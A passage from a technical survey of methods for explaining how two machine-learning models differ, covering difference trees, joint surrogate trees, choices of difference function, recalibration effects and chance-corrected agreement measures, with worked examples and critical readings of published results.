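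Mocca-SHAP's fidelity scores probably make it look better than it is. The method produces plots, not predictions, so Maier built a substitute test that classifies a new input by computing its SHAP values, finding the existing input with the most similar values and applying the rule for that input's cluster. But computing the SHAP values requires running both models on the new input, and the values add up to the output they explain, apart from a constant. So they already contain the answer the test is supposed to predict, while the baseline tree gets only the input's features. Mocca-SHAP's recovery of the planted causes is therefore stronger evidence for it than its fidelity scores.

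Two related methods approach disagreements differently. *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers* (Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki, 2021) generates intervals of feature values that show where models trained on the same data disagree. *Learning from Disagreement for Event Detection* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) looks for the features that contribute most to the differences. Rida and colleagues, whose team includes Renard, object that the intervals do not clearly show the disagreements across the whole input space, and that a ranking of features does not show where in that space the models disagree.

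### DeltaXplainer: rules for what an update changed

Their alternative, DeltaXplainer, is close to the plain recipe. It pools the two models' training data, labels each input 1 if the models disagree on it and 0 if they agree, fits a decision tree to these labels, and turns every branch that predicts disagreement into a rule. It also merges repeated tests on the same feature, so that "A > 10, A ≥ 30 and A ≤ 50" becomes "A between 30 and 50". The method works for two-class models with numerical features. Its only setting is the minimum leaf size, the smallest number of training inputs that a branch may end with. A larger minimum gives fewer and broader rules. The rules never overlap, because each input follows only one branch.

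Rida and colleagues tested the method on models from before and after a simulated drift, meaning a change in the data over time. They took 10,000 consecutive records, cut the sequence at a random point in its middle third and altered the records after the cut. The "before" model was a random forest of 100 trees trained on the first part, and the "after" model was a forest of the same size trained on both parts. There were three kinds of drift:

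- slight random noise on some of the features;
- a permutation, which shuffles feature values among the records;
- an abrupt shift, which adds 2 to at least two of the features after rescaling.

For artificial loan applications, with an abrupt shift in age, salary and education level, DeltaXplainer produced four rules. All of them require a salary above 170,824.88:

| Education level | Age | Applications covered |
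|---|---|---|
| above 9.17 | at most 129.62 | 199 |
| at most 6.17 | above 109.62 | 182 |
| 7.17 to 9.17 | at most 109.62 | 158 |
| 6.17 to 7.17 | above 129.62 | 101 |

Together the rules cover 640 applications, or 6.4% of the data. The impossible ages appear because the simulation raised the artificial applicants' ages. Rida and colleagues point out that the rules pick out extreme values of the shifted features, which links the disagreement to the drift. An applicant who received two different decisions could also look up the rule that applies to them. But the rules do not show which forest would grant the loan, because the merged label indicates only that the forests differ.

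The researchers measured fidelity on the 30% of records held out from the difference tree's training. The table gives average results over ten runs on ELEC2, a dataset on electricity prices. The last column gives the estimated accuracy of a "difference model" that always answers "agree".

| Drift | Minimum leaf size | Rules | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Always "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
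| Slight noise | 1 record | 61.5 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 93% | about 94% |
| Slight noise | 1% of records | 2.0 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 95% | about 94% |
| Permutation | 1 record | 549.6 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 59% | about 55% |
| Permutation | 10% of records | 2.6 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 62% | about 55% |
| Abrupt shift | 1 record | 45.0 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 97% | about 88% |
| Abrupt shift | 1% of records | 7.5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 96% | about 88% |

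The share of inputs on which the forests disagree can be estimated from the other results. The number of rules times their average coverage gives the share of inputs that the tree flags. Multiplying this by precision gives the share that it flags correctly, and dividing that by recall gives the estimate. For slight noise with no minimum leaf size, 61.5 rules cover an average of about 0.1% of the data each, so the tree flags about 6% of inputs. Precision and recall are equal, so the forests also disagree on about 6%.

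Accuracy is misleading when disagreement is this rare. Out of 1,000 inputs, the forests disagree on about 60, and the tree flags about 60. Only 23 of the flagged inputs are real disagreements, so the tree raises 37 false alarms and misses 37 disagreements, for an accuracy of about 93%. A model that always predicts "agree" makes 60 errors instead of 74 and scores 94%, but it finds no disagreements. The tree is still somewhat useful for finding them, since 39% of the inputs it flags are real disagreements, compared with 6% of inputs picked at random.

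The same experiments and Staufer's include more extreme cases. With slight noise on one version of the artificial loan data, the tree's accuracy was 99%, but its precision was 0.21 and its recall 0.12. Staufer's tree for the real bank marketing records was 99.1% accurate and had an F1 score of 0.14. Checks of a difference model's fidelity should therefore include precision and recall for the disagreements.

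The method succeeded most clearly on the abrupt shift. With a minimum leaf size of 1%, seven or eight rules captured 82% of the disagreements, and 86% of the inputs they flagged were real disagreements. The difference between two complicated models can also be much simpler than either model. On one version of the loan data, each model was a forest of 100 trees, but a single rule with two conditions captured the effect of the shift perfectly.

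The poor results for permutation seem to arise because the forests' disagreements, though common, follow no pattern that a tree can describe well. Rida and colleagues instead attribute the results to sparse, subtle differences between the forests, but the forests disagree on roughly 45% of the inputs. Adding rules hardly helps. With 550 rules instead of two or three, recall rises from 0.47 to 0.51 and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.55. In one version of the loan data, a single rule reached a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.64, while 453 rules reached only 0.61 and 0.56. The extra rules had probably fitted accidents of the training data. So the trade-off that the researchers describe, in which simpler explanations are less faithful, does not always hold.

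Too large a minimum leaf size can also hide real differences. A branch normally predicts disagreement only if the models disagree on more than half of its inputs. After the abrupt shift, they disagree on about 12% of all inputs, which is less than half of any branch that holds a quarter of the data. DeltaXplainer therefore returned no rules at that setting, so an empty list of rules does not mean that the models agree.

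It is less clear how well people can use the rules. Rida and colleagues judge readability by the number, length and coverage of the rules and leave user tests to future work. Maier interpreted all of Mocca-SHAP's plots alone and recommends a user study. Even in DeltaXplainer's successful case on ELEC2, the rules average 4.4 conditions each, so a reader has to take in about 33 conditions to learn what the update changed.

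## The third approach: build one model of both

A rule such as "the models differ on applicants with a salary above 170,000" leaves out what either model does with those applicants, or with anyone else. In *Interpretable Differencing of Machine Learning Models*, Haldar, Saha and colleagues (2023) see this lack of context as the main drawback of a direct difference tree, which is trained on the merged labels. People who work with a model usually have some idea of how it decides, and a difference is easier to understand if they can relate it to what they already know.

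A separate surrogate tree for each model supplies the context, but the two trees rarely have the same splits. On diabetes data, Haldar and colleagues fitted one tree to a logistic regression and another to a random forest. Both trees test blood glucose first, one at a threshold of 133.5 and the other at 129.5. A patient with a value of 131 therefore passes one test and fails the other, and the tests that follow differ too. To list every region where the trees disagree, an analyst has to pair each leaf (end point) of one tree with each leaf of the other and keep the pairs that overlap and have different labels. Two trees of depth six can have 64 leaves each, which makes up to 4,096 pairs.

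Haldar and colleagues' Joint Surrogate Tree puts both surrogates into one diagram. Near the top, the surrogates share tests. At a divergence node, the tree splits into one branch for model A and another for model B, which share no tests from there on. For the diabetes models, the joint tree starts with a single glucose threshold of 127.5, has seven divergence nodes and produces nine difference rules.

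### How the joint tree grows

An ordinary tree algorithm starts at the top, tries every test of the form "feature j is below t" and keeps the one that best separates the labels. A common measure of separation is entropy, which is 0 when all the labels in a group are the same and 1 when two labels are equally common. Let H_A(j, t) be the average entropy of A's labels in the two groups that a test creates, weighted by the size of the groups, and let H_B(j, t) be the same for B's labels. The best separate tests leave the impurities

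I_A = min H_A(j, t) and I_B = min H_B(j, t),

while the best common test leaves

I_AB = min [H_A(j, t) + H_B(j, t)].

Each minimum runs over all features and thresholds. The tree diverges when

I_A + I_B ≤ α · I_AB.

The left side can never exceed I_AB, because choosing the best test for each model separately leaves no more impurity than using one test for both. With α = 1, the tree therefore diverges immediately into two separate surrogates. With α = 0.9, it diverges only where separate tests leave at least 10% less impurity than the common one. When Haldar and colleagues varied α, the results hardly changed below about 0.5, but the number of rules rose sharply as α approached 1.

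The main experiments used a simpler condition, in which the tree diverges if I_A = 0 or I_B = 0. This strongly favours shared tests, because the surrogates diverge only when a single test can perfectly separate the inputs by one model's labels, or when that model gives all the remaining inputs the same label.

For the eight sentences in the sarcasm example, the best first test for both detectors is "is it a question?", which leaves an impurity of 0.49 for each, so the surrogates share it. They also share the best test for the other six sentences, "does it contain a negation?". No feature separates the two sentences with negations, and each detector flags a different one, so the labels tie in both surrogates. If both ties are broken the same way, the joint tree shows no difference, although the detectors disagree on both sentences. A direct difference tree needs only the negation test to find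 them.

To find the difference regions, the analyst pairs only leaves below the same divergence node. Each overlapping pair with different labels gives one region, whose rule combines the shared tests above the node with the tests on the two branches.

Haldar and colleagues illustrate this with a logistic regression and a random forest trained on part of a dataset of 569 breast tumours. Their diagram identifies the features by number. In the dataset's standard order, feature 22 is the perimeter of the largest cell nuclei and feature 29 measures how irregular their outlines are. Label 0 means malignant and label 1 means benign.

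- The first test, which both surrogates share, is whether the perimeter is below 116.05.
- If it is not, the tree diverges. The forest's surrogate labels all these tumours malignant. The regression's surrogate labels them benign if the perimeter is below 118.85 and feature 29 is below 0.1, and malignant otherwise.
- If the perimeter is below 116.05, the surrogates share another test, on feature 27. For values below 0.14 the tree diverges again, because a single test on feature 23 sorts the forest's labels perfectly.

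At large perimeters, the models disagree in one region, where the perimeter is between 116.05 and 118.85 and feature 29 is below 0.1. A direct tree could return the same rule. The joint tree also shows that the forest classifies every tumour with a perimeter above 116.05 as malignant, while the regression classifies tumours slightly above that threshold as benign if their outlines are regular.

An optional refinement step splits only the leaves that contribute to a difference region and in which the original model gives more than one label. Each round adds one level to the tree at those leaves.

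### Fewer rules, but more missed disagreements

Haldar and colleagues tested the method on 13 public datasets. For each one, they trained a range of models and chose two pairs to compare, the one with the largest gap in accuracy and the one with the smallest. They limited all trees to depth six and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

The joint trees produced an average of 21 rules, compared with 337 for separate surrogates. For one pair of models on eye-movement data, the number fell from 1,054 to 36. Precision was 1.6% lower on average, which was not statistically significant. Recall was 23% lower, and the separate trees had higher recall for 22 of the 26 pairs.

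Haldar and colleagues say that joint training does not harm fidelity. This is roughly true of each surrogate's fidelity to its own model, which usually changed by less than three percentage points. But the surrogates can describe the difference between the models much worse even when each one imitates its own model about as well as before. On a dataset of artificial waveforms, a neural network and a forest disagreed on 11% of inputs. The joint surrogates matched their models on 79% and 84% of inputs, slightly more than the separate ones did. Yet recall fell from 0.32 to 0.02, and only 10% of the inputs that the joint tree flagged were real disagreements, no better than a random selection. Surrogates that get a fifth of a model's labels wrong are too coarse to locate such a small difference. Sharing tests probably also leads them to make the same mistakes, so they agree on inputs where the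 models disagree.

One round of refinement raised precision by 11% on average but lowered recall by another 15%, and the number of rules rose from 21 to 29. Growing the whole tree to depth seven instead produced 41 rules, with slightly lower precision and higher recall. Haldar and colleagues recommend refinement only when precision matters most.

### The 90% gain over a direct tree

The comparison with other methods covers the nine datasets with two classes, or 18 pairs of models. It includes a boosted-tree model trained on the merged labels, which is too complex to read but gives an idea of how predictable the disagreements are. It also includes the grounded rule sets of an earlier method. Plain averages of the published results are:

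| Method | Mean F1 score | Mean number of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate surrogate trees | 0.55 | 158 |
| Boosted trees on merged labels | 0.53 | not readable as rules |
| Joint Surrogate Tree | 0.49 | 16 |
| Direct difference tree | 0.43 | 11 |
| Grounded rule sets | 0.35 | 38 |

Haldar and colleagues report that the joint tree improves on the direct tree's F1 score by about 90% on average, even though the rise from 0.43 to 0.49 is much smaller than that. They calculated the percentage change for each pair of models and then averaged the percentages, so pairs with very low starting scores had a large effect. For one pair on a credit dataset, the score rose from 0.03 to 0.19, a gain of 0.16 but an increase of more than 500%. For the other pair on the same data, it rose from 0.02 to 0.10, or 400%. These two pairs account for almost two thirds of the summed percentages, and the median increase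 is about 6%. The average leaves out a pair for which the direct tree scored zero, since any percentage increase from zero is infinite. Relative to the joint tree's score, the direct tree's score is about 21% lower on the same pairs.

A score of 0.19 is also low. A difference model that flags every input has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the disagreement rate p, so its F1 score is 2p/(1 + p). The first pair of credit models disagreed on 23% of inputs, so flagging everything would score 0.37. It would beat the joint tree on 7 of the 16 pairs for which the main results list the disagreement rate. Flagging everything would explain nothing, though, and the joint tree was more precise on the credit data, where 40% of the inputs it flagged were real disagreements, compared with 23% for flagging everything. But a large relative gain between two scores this low is weak evidence that either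 tree describes the difference well.

The joint tree's advantage over the direct tree was also not significant, with a p-value of 0.043, above the threshold of 0.025 that Haldar and colleagues set to allow for several comparisons. In a larger comparison with ten pairs per dataset, the joint tree scored higher on 62 of 90 pairs, which was significant, and the direct tree scored 14% lower on average. As Haldar and colleagues acknowledge, many of these pairs share a model, so the results are not independent and the test overstates the evidence. On the four datasets with more than two classes, which the table excludes, the averages are almost equal, at 0.42 for the joint tree and 0.41 for the direct one. The joint tree is probably slightly more accurate, but the stronger reason to prefer it is the context it provides.

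As evidence for that context, Haldar and colleagues compare which features matter most in each tree. For two classifiers of forged banknotes, the four features have the same order of importance in the joint tree as in the classifiers, whereas the direct tree does not use the second most important feature at all. The joint tree therefore reflects the models' own logic, which is expected because it is trained to imitate them. The direct tree may still be correct, because a feature can matter a great deal to both models and be irrelevant to where they differ. Haldar and colleagues measure readability by counting rules and conditions, so whether the context helps people remains untested.

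### Planted changes and an advertising model

In another experiment, Haldar and colleagues changed the training data and checked whether the joint tree revealed the change. They chose a random rule, flipped the label of each training record that satisfied it, with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and retrained the model. They counted the change as recovered if at least one difference rule had a similarity score of at least 0.3 with the chosen rule. Recovery became more common as the flip probability rose, and the joint tree did better than separate surrogates. Separate trees tend to break the affected region into many small pieces, none of which resembles the chosen rule. However, the threshold is lenient, and a joint tree could pass while also listing rules that have little to do with the change.

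The case study uses a model that predicts who will respond to an advertisement, trained on synthetic data based on a real campaign. A search for bias found that the model predicted far more responses among non-homeowners than actually occurred. Homeowners received a favourable prediction only 0.48 times as often as non-homeowners. A correction method then adjusted predictions near the decision boundary, which raised the ratio to 1.1 with almost no loss of accuracy. But the joint tree showed that, for non-homeowners outside the ages of 25 to 34, the corrected model predicted responses where the original had not. The correction had apparently increased some predictions for a group whose predictions were already too high.

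An overall ratio can hide this kind of side effect, but the result is also puzzling. As Haldar and colleagues describe the correction, it gives *unfavourable* predictions to the favoured group when the model's confidence is low, so it should not have raised any of that group's predictions. A simultaneous change in the decision threshold could explain the increase, and so could an error in the surrogates. Haldar and colleagues report no precision for these rules, so an auditor would want to check the two models' actual predictions for that group.

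### Grounded rule sets

Nair et al. (2021), in *What Changed?*, had earlier aligned two surrogates without joining them. Their method approximates each of two binary classifiers with a set of Boolean rules. A step they call grounding adds conditions that make the two sets easier to compare, and lets the rules for the first model influence the choice of rules for the second. The method then solves an assignment problem to pair the rules so that their total similarity is highest. It measures both statistical similarity (roughly, whether two rules cover the same inputs) and semantic similarity (whether their conditions are alike). Unpaired or poorly matched rules point to a change. Nair et al. report that the method reliably recovers changes they had planted.

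Haldar and colleagues object that a strict one-to-one pairing may not exist, since an updated model might replace one broad rule with two narrow ones. They also find that the grounded rules predict disagreements poorly, and their detailed results suggest that this is because the rules flag too many inputs. Recall was 1.00 for ten of the 18 pairs, and on the credit data precision was about equal to the disagreement rate, so the rules flagged practically every input. This even gave them the best F1 score of any method on those data. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well grounded rules show the correspondence between two models' rules, which is what Nair et al. designed them to do.

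### The model's identity as an input

Blandfort and colleagues describe the third approach as fitting a single model to one table of all the outputs, with an extra column showing which model produced each output. The joint tree is one case of this approach. In a tree, a test on that column would do the same as a divergence node.

Analysis of variance treats the scores as the quantity to explain, and the input features and the model's identity as the factors. In the sarcasm example, the table has 16 rows. Detector A's average score is 0.41 and B's is 0.34, and the analysis tests whether a gap this large could be due to chance. Adding an interaction between identity and a feature shows where the gap arises, here mostly on the questions. With or without the interaction, the analysis misses the disagreement on the negations, because both detectors average 0.50 there.

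Each sentence appears twice in the table, so a proper analysis compares the two scores within each sentence. Testing whether the gap depends on a feature is then the same as testing whether the signed difference A(x) − B(x) depends on it. For two models run on the same inputs, this form of the third approach therefore reduces to the second. It is more useful with many models, or when the models have processed different inputs, so the analyst cannot merge their outputs one by one.

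Blandfort and colleagues also mention probabilistic models such as Dawid–Skene, which combines labels from several observers while estimating how often each one errs. It needs more than two observers because, with two possible labels, two models produce only four combinations of answers, and the shares of those combinations give only three independent numbers. The method has to estimate five: how common the positive label really is, and two error rates for each model.

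A fusion model is the neural-network version of this idea. Once it is trained, an analyst can give it the same input with each model's code and compare the predictions, or use a heatmap to see which parts of the input matter under each code. The network can also learn a vector for each model or person, and clustering these vectors groups the models or people that behave alike. This could help with recommender systems, where each user has rated too few items for a separate analysis.

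Blandfort and colleagues note that researchers have rarely used fusion networks for analysis, and they urge extra care in interpreting them. The network may ignore the code. If two models disagree on 2% of inputs, a network that gives the same answer for both can be right on 99% of the rows in the table, because it matches one of the models on each disagreement. Analysts should check its accuracy on the disagreements separately.

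### Scores, unreadable features and greedy choices

Haldar and colleagues apply their method only to classifiers and compare only labels, so it would miss the gap between the sarcasm detectors' scores on the questions. For models that predict numbers, they suggest choosing a cut-off and treating any larger difference as a disagreement, but the surrogates would then have to imitate numbers as well. Existing trees can imitate a single model's numbers. *LIMEtree* (2020) fits one regression tree to a model's probabilities for several classes at once, and a tree built the same way could probably fit two models' scores. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026), which compares surrogates for a single forest, includes trees with a small regression model in each leaf.

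The features also have to mean something to a reader. A rule about the brightness of one pixel is not useful in the way a rule about blood glucose is, and Haldar and colleagues leave images and language as an open problem.

Finally, the algorithm picks the best test at each node without looking ahead, so it may miss a better joint tree of the same depth. Finding the best tree is hard even for one model. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) cites a 1976 proof that the problem is NP-complete, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly, but it also lists exact algorithms that faster computers have since made practical. A joint version would have to weigh the fidelity of both surrogates against the number of tests they share. DeltaXplainer, which Rida and colleagues published a few months after the joint tree, avoids this trade-off because it fits only one tree.

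## How the choice of difference function changes what is found

Most of the methods described so far merge two models' outputs by recording only whether the labels match, but many other difference functions are possible. In the eight-sentence example, the choice of function determines whether negations, questions or emoji come out as the main difference between the two sarcasm detectors. It also determines whether explaining the difference is a classification or a regression task, and whether adjusting one model's scores without changing its decisions would change the result.

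### Functions for labels and scores

Write a and b for the scores that models A and B give to one input, read as probabilities of the positive label. With more than two classes, write p_c and q_c for the probabilities that A and B give to class c. The main candidates for d are:

- The 0-1 indicator, which is 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match.
- The signed difference, a − b.
- The absolute difference, |a − b|.
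- The log-odds difference, ln(a/(1 − a)) − ln(b/(1 − b)). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so this function compares the scores by their ratio.
- Total variation, ½ Σ |p_c − q_c|, summed over the classes. With two classes it equals the absolute difference.
- Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p_c ln(p_c/q_c).
- Jensen-Shannon divergence, which takes the midpoint between the two sets of probabilities and averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences from A to the midpoint and from B to the midpoint.

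| Function | Keeps | Discards | If A and B swap places | If someone recalibrates one model | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 indicator | whether the labels differ | direction, size, confidence | same value | same value, unless a label changes | classification |
| Signed difference | direction and size | whether the labels differ | opposite sign | changes | regression |
| Absolute difference | size | direction, whether the labels differ | same value | changes | regression |
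| Log-odds difference | direction and ratio of the odds | size in probability, whether the labels differ | opposite sign | changes | regression |
| Total variation | size over all classes | direction, which classes differ | same value | changes | regression |
| Kullback-Leibler | cost of relying on B if A is right | direction, which classes differ | different value | changes | regression |
| Jensen-Shannon | size over all classes, on a bounded scale | direction, which classes differ | same value | changes | regression |

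Klabunde and colleagues describe several difference functions that, when averaged over inputs, measure how similar two neural networks are. They note that people often use Kullback-Leibler divergence to train one model to imitate another, whereas Jensen-Shannon divergence is a common choice for measuring similarity alone. An analyst who wants to explain the difference needs the value for each input rather than the average.

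Two of the functions can be infinite. The log-odds difference is infinite if one model gives a score of exactly 0 or 1 and the other does not, and Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite if B assigns zero probability to a class to which A assigns a positive probability. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 occur in practice because a random forest often scores an input by the share of its trees that vote for a label, and all the trees can vote the same way. The usual fix is to replace 0 with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If the forest's score is 0 and the other model's is 0.05, the log-odds difference is −1.7 when 0 is replaced with 0.01 and −10.9 when it is replaced with one in a million. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem, since it never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.

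### The eight sentences under each function

The two sentences in each pair get the same values, except that the signs differ for the negations.

| Pair | 0-1 indicator | Signed difference | Absolute difference | Log-odds difference | Kullback-Leibler, A to B | Kullback-Leibler, B to A | Jensen-Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 1 | +0.10 and −0.10 | 0.10 | +0.40 and −0.40 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.005 |
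| Questions | 0 | +0.35 | 0.35 | +2.54 | 0.333 | 0.556 | 0.097 |
| Emoji | 0 | −0.049 | 0.049 | −3.96 | 0.046 | 0.148 | 0.016 |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0-1 indicator picks out the negations, the absolute difference is largest for the questions, and the log-odds difference is largest in magnitude for the emoji, so a small tree trained on each of these columns would start with a different test. Like the absolute difference, the two divergences are largest for the questions, but they rank the emoji second and the negations last. When one model's score is 0.55 and the other's is 0.45, neither is confident, so relying on the wrong one does little harm.

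The signed difference for the negations averages zero, although the detectors disagree on both sentences. A regression tree predicts the average of the training values in each leaf, so it would predict "no difference" for both negations and plain sentences. Someone who needs to know the direction should therefore also check the average absolute difference in each region. If it is large while the average signed difference is near zero, the models differ in both directions within that region, and the features do not distinguish the two directions.

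The 0-1 indicator is the only function in the table that depends on the threshold. At 0.5, the detectors disagree on the negations. At 0.7, they would disagree only on the questions, and at 0.02 only on the emoji. The indicator is 1 when the threshold lies between the two scores and 0 otherwise, so its average over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is the absolute difference. The absolute difference is therefore a reasonable default for someone who does not yet know the threshold.

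Other functions fall between the two. Klabunde and colleagues include one from Bhojanapalli and colleagues called surrogate churn, which is unrelated to surrogate trees. It divides each model's probabilities by that model's largest probability, raises the results to a power α, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between the models. Bhojanapalli and colleagues use α = 1 by default and show that the function approaches the 0-1 indicator as α grows. For the detectors, α = 1 gives 0.31 for the questions and 0.18 for the negations. The order reverses at α = 2, with 0.22 for the questions and 0.33 for the negations, and at α = 5 the values are 0.07 and 0.63.

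### Recalibrating one model

A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the inputs it scores at 0.3 turn out to be positive. People often correct a badly calibrated model after training by passing its scores through an increasing function. This preserves the model's ranking of the inputs, and often the labels it predicts.

Suppose detector B turns out to be too cautious, and its owner doubles the log-odds of every score. A score of 0.60 becomes 0.69, 0.45 becomes 0.40, 0.20 becomes 0.06 and 0.05 becomes 0.003. No score crosses 0.5, so the 0-1 indicator still picks out the negations. The other results change:

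| Pair | Absolute difference before | Absolute difference after | Log-odds difference before (size) | Log-odds difference after (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Questions | 0.35 | 0.26 | 2.54 | 2.13 |
| Emoji | 0.049 | 0.002 | 3.96 | 1.02 |
| Plain | 0 | 0.14 | 0 | 1.39 |

By log-odds, the detectors differ most on the questions, then on the plain sentences, where they had agreed perfectly, and then on the emoji. The original finding about emoji came mostly from how B's scores represented its confidence. It is therefore worth calibrating both models on the same data before explaining a difference in their scores, unless the analyst wants to study the calibration itself.

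If the positive label has become rarer everywhere, the owner may recalibrate the model by adding the same constant to every log-odds. The signed log-odds difference then shifts by that constant on every input, so a regression tree trained on it keeps the same splits. The signed difference in probability shifts by different amounts on different inputs, so the splits can change. For example, halving the odds lowers a score of 0.50 to 0.33 but a score of 0.05 only to 0.026.

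### Matching the function to the question

If a lender has a fixed cut-off and wants to know which applicants would get different decisions from the two models, it needs the 0-1 indicator, because the size of a score difference doesn't matter for an applicant whom both models reject.

For an insurer that sets prices from the score, every difference between the two models' scores matters. The signed difference shows which groups of customers would pay more under the new model, and its average multiplied by the number of customers gives the change in the total charged. The absolute difference shows whose prices would change most in either direction, including in groups where increases and decreases cancel out.

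The log-odds difference suits rare events. Suppose detector A gives an emoji sentence a one-in-1,000 chance of being sarcastic, and B gives it one in 20. For a million such sentences, A's estimate implies that 1,000 are sarcastic, and B's implies 50,000. If the models were predicting a disease instead of sarcasm, that gap could decide how many hospital beds to plan for, even though both models would label every patient healthy.

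If A's probabilities are right, Kullback-Leibler divergence gives the expected extra penalty for forecasting with B's instead, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Its asymmetry is useful here because the penalty for using the wrong model depends on which model is right. For the emoji, the divergence is 0.046 if A is right and 0.148 if B is right, since A would then have been far too sure that nothing would happen.

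Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the two models equally, so it suits comparisons where neither has priority. If a coin toss picks one of the models and a label is drawn from that model's probabilities, the divergence measures how much the label reveals about which model was picked. Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to the same set of classes, such as all dog breeds in an image classifier.

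The published definitions do not all allow these choices. Haldar and colleagues define the problem with a function whose values cannot be negative. This excludes the signed difference and the signed log-odds difference, so the function cannot show the direction of a disagreement. Their experiments use only the 0-1 indicator, which makes explaining the difference a classification task. Blandfort and colleagues allow negative values. They recommend the indicator or the absolute difference for finding when two models disagree, and subtraction for finding the direction. The direction matters, for example, when an analyst wants to know which features make sarcasm detector A, but not B, label a sentence sarcastic.

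Restricting the difference function to non-negative values matters little for Haldar and colleagues' method, because their joint tree shows each model's label in every region. It matters more for a direct difference tree such as DeltaXplainer's, whose rules leave out the direction of the disagreement. Two non-negative functions can recover the direction if one is 1 only when A alone predicts yes and the other is 1 only when B alone does. Maier's labels for Mocca-SHAP keep the same information in a single classification task by recording the pair of classes the models predicted.

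Regression has an advantage when disagreements are rare. Maier's baseline tree for house prices had only 17 disagreements to learn from, but a score difference would have given it a value for each of the 246 records. However, the tree may then use its few splits on large score differences that never change a decision, as happens in the example.

### Unequal costs of confusion

The 0-1 indicator counts every pair of unequal labels the same. If one image classifier outputs "husky" and the other outputs "malamute", that counts as much as "husky" and "fire engine". The alternative is a table of penalties for pairs of labels, with d returning the entry for the pair the two models output.

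The maximum discrepancy competition, a 2020 method for comparing image classifiers, measures the discrepancy between two labels by their distance in WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy from general to specific. The method searches for the images on which two classifiers' labels are furthest apart.

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers disagree on 70 of 1,000 photographs. On 60, they name different breeds of dog, two steps apart in the hierarchy. On the other ten, one classifier names a dog and the other a vehicle, 20 steps apart. Under the 0-1 indicator, the breed disagreements make up 86% of the total difference, and a difference model would mostly describe photographs of dogs. If each disagreement is weighted by distance, the breed disagreements contribute 120 and the dog-vehicle disagreements 200, so those ten photographs account for most of the total.

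Distance in a hierarchy of meanings is only a proxy for how serious a mistake is. An edible mushroom and a deadly one may be close together in the hierarchy. A hospital or a lender would do better to set its own penalties for mistakes, and these need not be symmetric. If A is the current credit model and B its replacement, an applicant who would newly be refused may matter more to the lender's regulator than one who would newly be accepted. Such penalties still satisfy Haldar and colleagues' condition, since none is negative.

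### Correcting for chance and accuracy

A disagreement rate of 10% is hard to interpret unless we know what rate to expect. Two accurate models cannot disagree often, and two models that approve nearly everyone will agree most of the time even if they refuse entirely different people. Klabunde and colleagues describe corrections for both effects.

To correct for accuracy, one option is to divide the disagreement rate by one model's error rate. This is not symmetric. If the error rates are 1% and 10% and the models disagree on 10% of inputs, the result is 10 or 1, depending on which model the analyst divides by. A symmetric version uses the bounds that the error rates place on disagreement:

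(dis − min) / (max − min),

where min is the gap between the two error rates and max is their sum, capped at 1. Klabunde and colleagues write that a value of 0 indicates perfect agreement. More exactly, it means as little disagreement as the error rates allow, which is perfect agreement only when the two rates are equal.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance instead. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement p_e that two unrelated models would reach if they used each label as often as A and B do:

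κ = 1 − dis / (1 − p_e), with p_e = Σ (A's share of label c) × (B's share of label c).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance. Error consistency, a related measure, applies the same formula to whether each model's answers were right or wrong. Its expected agreement therefore depends on the two models' accuracies rather than on how often each model uses each label.

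These measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of models. The table shows the results for the sarcasm detectors and for the two language models from Luo and colleagues' data that gave opposite answers to 250 yes-or-no puzzles. The puzzle results assume that one model always answered "Yes" and the other always answered "No", which is consistent with their recorded errors.

| Measure | Sarcasm detectors | Yes-or-no puzzles |
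|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 0.25 | 1 |
| Disagreement divided by the first model's error rate | 2 | 1.95 |
| Position between the bounds | 1 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.47 | 0 |
| Error consistency | −0.14 | −1.00 |

The sarcasm detectors agree on 75% of the eight sentences. This is considerably more than chance by kappa, because each detector labels three sentences sarcastic, and unrelated detectors that did the same would agree on 53%. But it is slightly less than expected by error consistency, because two detectors with an accuracy of 7/8 and unrelated errors would agree on 78%.

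For the puzzles, kappa is 0, the value for two unrelated models, even though the two models never gave the same answer. A model that always gives the same label agrees with any other model exactly as often as would be expected by chance, so kappa cannot detect a relationship. Error consistency is close to its minimum because each model was right exactly where the other was wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) raises a similar objection to kappa and proposes a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). In one worked example, kappa and the related Scott's pi are both 0.00 because observed and expected agreement are equal, and their probabilistic versions are only slightly different from zero. Error consistency overestimates the similarity because its observed agreement ignores how much probability the models gave to their answers. CAPA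 takes these probabilities into account, and the paper concludes that it alone reflects the similarity visible in the individual answers. The example was built to separate the measures, so it shows that they can diverge but not how often they do on real models.

Using probabilities also changes the meaning of agreement. A natural measure is the chance that two answers match when one is drawn from each model's probabilities. Both sarcasm detectors give the plain sentences a score of 0.20, but their agreement by this measure is only 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. Two identical models that spread their probability over more than one answer would therefore score lower than two identical models that put it all on one. This is sensible for language models that sample their answers at random, but odd for classifiers that always return the most probable label.

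All of these corrections apply to a whole set of inputs. Dividing every merged output by the same constant would not change any split in a difference tree, so the corrections matter when comparing several pairs of models, or several regions for the same pair. Suppose two credit models disagree on 10% of applicants in each of two regions. In the first region, both models approve 95% of applicants. Unrelated models with that approval rate would disagree on 9.5%, so kappa is −0.05. In the second, both approve half, unrelated models would disagree on 50%, and kappa is 0.80. The disagreement rate is the same in both regions, even though the models refuse almost none of the same applicants in the first.

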